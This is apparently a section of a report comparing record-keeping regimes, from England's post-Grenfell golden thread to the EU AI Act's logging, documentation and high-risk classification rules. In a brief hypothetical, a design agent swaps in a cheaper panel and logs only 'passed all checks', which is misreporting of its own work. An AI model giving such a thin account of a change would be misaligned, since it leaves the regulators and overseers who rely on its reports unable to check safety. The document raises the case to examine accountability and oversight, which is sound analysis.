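On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. An earlier plan had specified zinc panels, but the project team switched to these cheaper ones.

In the project's fire safety strategy, a firm of fire consultants wrote that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread over the outside of the building. The firm promised to confirm this with an analysis in a later version, but never issued that version. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the firms involved had failed to establish who was responsible for the safety of the cladding. Anyone who opened the file could have seen that the analysis was missing, but each firm could assume that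 another was dealing with it.

After the Grenfell Tower fire, the engineer Judith Hackitt reviewed building regulation for the government and found that owners often lacked reliable information about how their buildings were designed and built. In 2018 she called for a "golden thread", a digital record that stays with a building throughout its life. The Building Safety Act 2022 put this into law. In England, the requirement applies to residential buildings that contain at least two homes and are either at least 18 metres high or at least seven storeys.

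The law firm Trowers & Hamlins explains that separate regulations cover the two main stages of a building's life. During design and construction, the client must arrange for the record, and the designers and contractors must contribute to it. Once people move in, the duty passes to the "accountable persons", usually the owners or managers. *The Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.) (England) Regulations 2024* (2024) list what they must keep. According to CIBSE Journal's *Grasp the thread*, the record must contain the information needed to manage the building safely and to show that someone is doing so.

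At the design stage, an application to start building must explain the approach to complying with building regulations and why it is appropriate. During construction, a log must describe each controlled change, give the reason for it, name the people who advised on it, and explain how the building will still comply. The Building Safety Regulator must approve the design before work starts, approve major changes before the contractor makes them, and issue a completion certificate before anyone moves in.

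If a design agent replaced one panel with a cheaper one, writing "passed all checks" in that log would not be enough, and somebody would have to show how the new panel meets the fire requirements on this building. The regulator can refuse a poorly explained change, but it relies on what the applicant submits and cannot repeat every calculation. It was part of the Health and Safety Executive until January 2026, when it became a separate public body.

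### Logs and technical documents under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that it classifies as high-risk to keep two kinds of record. The provider is the firm that develops the system or has it developed under its own name.

Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The purposes of these logs, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, include spotting situations where the system may present a risk and monitoring it after sale. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act does not state which data to log, apart from a short list for remote biometric identification. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it.

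Under Article 11, the provider must also prepare technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into use, and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose and version, data, risk management, dated and signed test reports, and the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions. Under Article 18, the provider must keep these documents for ten years after the system goes on the market.

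The rationale required by Annex IV covers the design of the AI system, not the individual decisions the system makes. If the Act applied to a structural design agent, the provider would have to document why it chose its model and how it tested that model, and the log would show when the agent ran. Neither the documentation nor the log would have to include the agent's reason for picking bracket A for a particular engine. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, but it excludes critical-infrastructure systems and systems that are high-risk under the product-safety route.

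Six months is also short for engineering. A firm could lawfully delete the logs of a design run before anyone builds the part, unless another rule or the system's purpose requires it to keep them longer.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is an interpretation of the Act, not a ruling, but it fits the GKN case, where the engineer's review left no entry in the log.

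*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, raises another problem. Outsiders need a log they can believe without trusting the firm that kept it, but Article 12 does not explicitly require logs to be tamper-evident.

### The missing logging standard

A firm that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal) can presume it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. No harmonised standard for logging is available yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by then.

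Two draft standards would help with Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes common capabilities for logging events in AI systems and a shared way to structure the information. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* in June that it had reached the final draft stage. The European draft, EN 18229-1, had reached the earlier public enquiry stage. iTeh Standards' listing *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970.

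According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the European draft includes requirements for using risk management to decide which events to log. Two agents could therefore both comply while keeping very different logs. For an agent that runs simulations, a good risk analysis would include failed runs and changed load files among the events to record, but a log based on a poor analysis could omit both and still be in the right format.

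### When a design agent counts as high-risk

Under one test in the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the product. GKN's agent prepares load files and does not become part of an engine, so it would not count as a safety component, even though a mistake in those files could endanger passengers.

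The law has changed since the Commission published that draft in May. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July and added a paragraph stating that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components". The narrower reading, which excludes design agents, seems better because the amended definition still begins with "a component of a product or of an AI system", although the new paragraph could include them if read alone. The Commission's final guidelines could settle the point. It plans to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor.

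The other route to high-risk status covers a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in the management and operation of electricity, gas, water and heating supplies. In its draft examples, the European Commission interprets this narrowly. A system that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage is not high-risk, because it only adds to the operators' options. A system that forecasts imbalances on the grid is not high-risk either. A bad forecast could affect the grid's stability, but the link to possible harm is indirect. An agent that ranks pairs of line failures for planners is even further removed from operating the grid.

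The table applies both routes to some invented cases.

| What the AI does | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Prepares loads for a jet-engine part | Outside, because it is not part of the engine |
| Writes ordinary code for a lift's doors | Outside, because the finished code is not an AI system |
| Controls a lift's doors while people use it | High-risk, with the Act's record duties from 2 August 2028 |
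| Stops a factory robot when someone comes near | High-risk, but with record duties under the machinery rules |
| Ranks line failures for a grid planner | Probably outside |
| Disconnects customers to prevent a grid collapse | Probably high-risk, with record duties from 2 December 2027 |

The 2026 amendment set both dates, which are later than in the original Act. It also added machinery to the products, such as aircraft, to which Articles 11, 12, 18 and 19 do not apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For aircraft, it must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. The record-keeping duties for an AI system built into a jet engine would therefore come from aviation law.

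A high-risk system already on the market before the EU AI Act's requirements for it take effect stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. An AI agent may soon lose this exemption if replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

Other rules can still apply to the work of an agent that the EU AI Act does not cover. The lift, for example, needs its own safety assessment whether a person or an agent wrote its door code.

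### How the regimes compare

None of these regimes expressly requires a firm to keep a model's stated reasoning. They require reasons in the form of arguments that a qualified person can examine. An agent could draft these arguments, so the column on who checks the record is as important as the column on what the record contains.

| Regime | What the firm keeps | Who checks | Events or reasons | Status in late 2026 |
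|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix B and NQA-1 (US nuclear) | Design analyses, software versions and limits, reviews, tests | People who did not do the original design; NRC inspectors | Both | Long established; NRC rules under revision |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US medicines and devices) | Audit trails, signatures, evidence that the system works | The firm; FDA inspectors | Events | In force, with some discretion over enforcement |
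| V&V 40 and FDA simulation guidance (devices) | Context of use, model risk, evidence of credibility | The manufacturer; FDA reviewers | Mainly reasons, backed by tests | Voluntary standard and non-binding guidance |
| FDA draft on AI (drugs) | Context of use, credibility plan, results, departures from the plan | The sponsor; FDA reviewers | Mainly reasons, backed by tests | Draft |
| Golden thread (tall residential buildings in England) | Design information, changes and why they comply, safety information | Clients and accountable persons; the Building Safety Regulator | Both | In force |
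| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Logs for at least six months; technical documents for ten years | The provider; an outside body for some products; national authorities | Events for each run; reasons for the AI system's own design | Record duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
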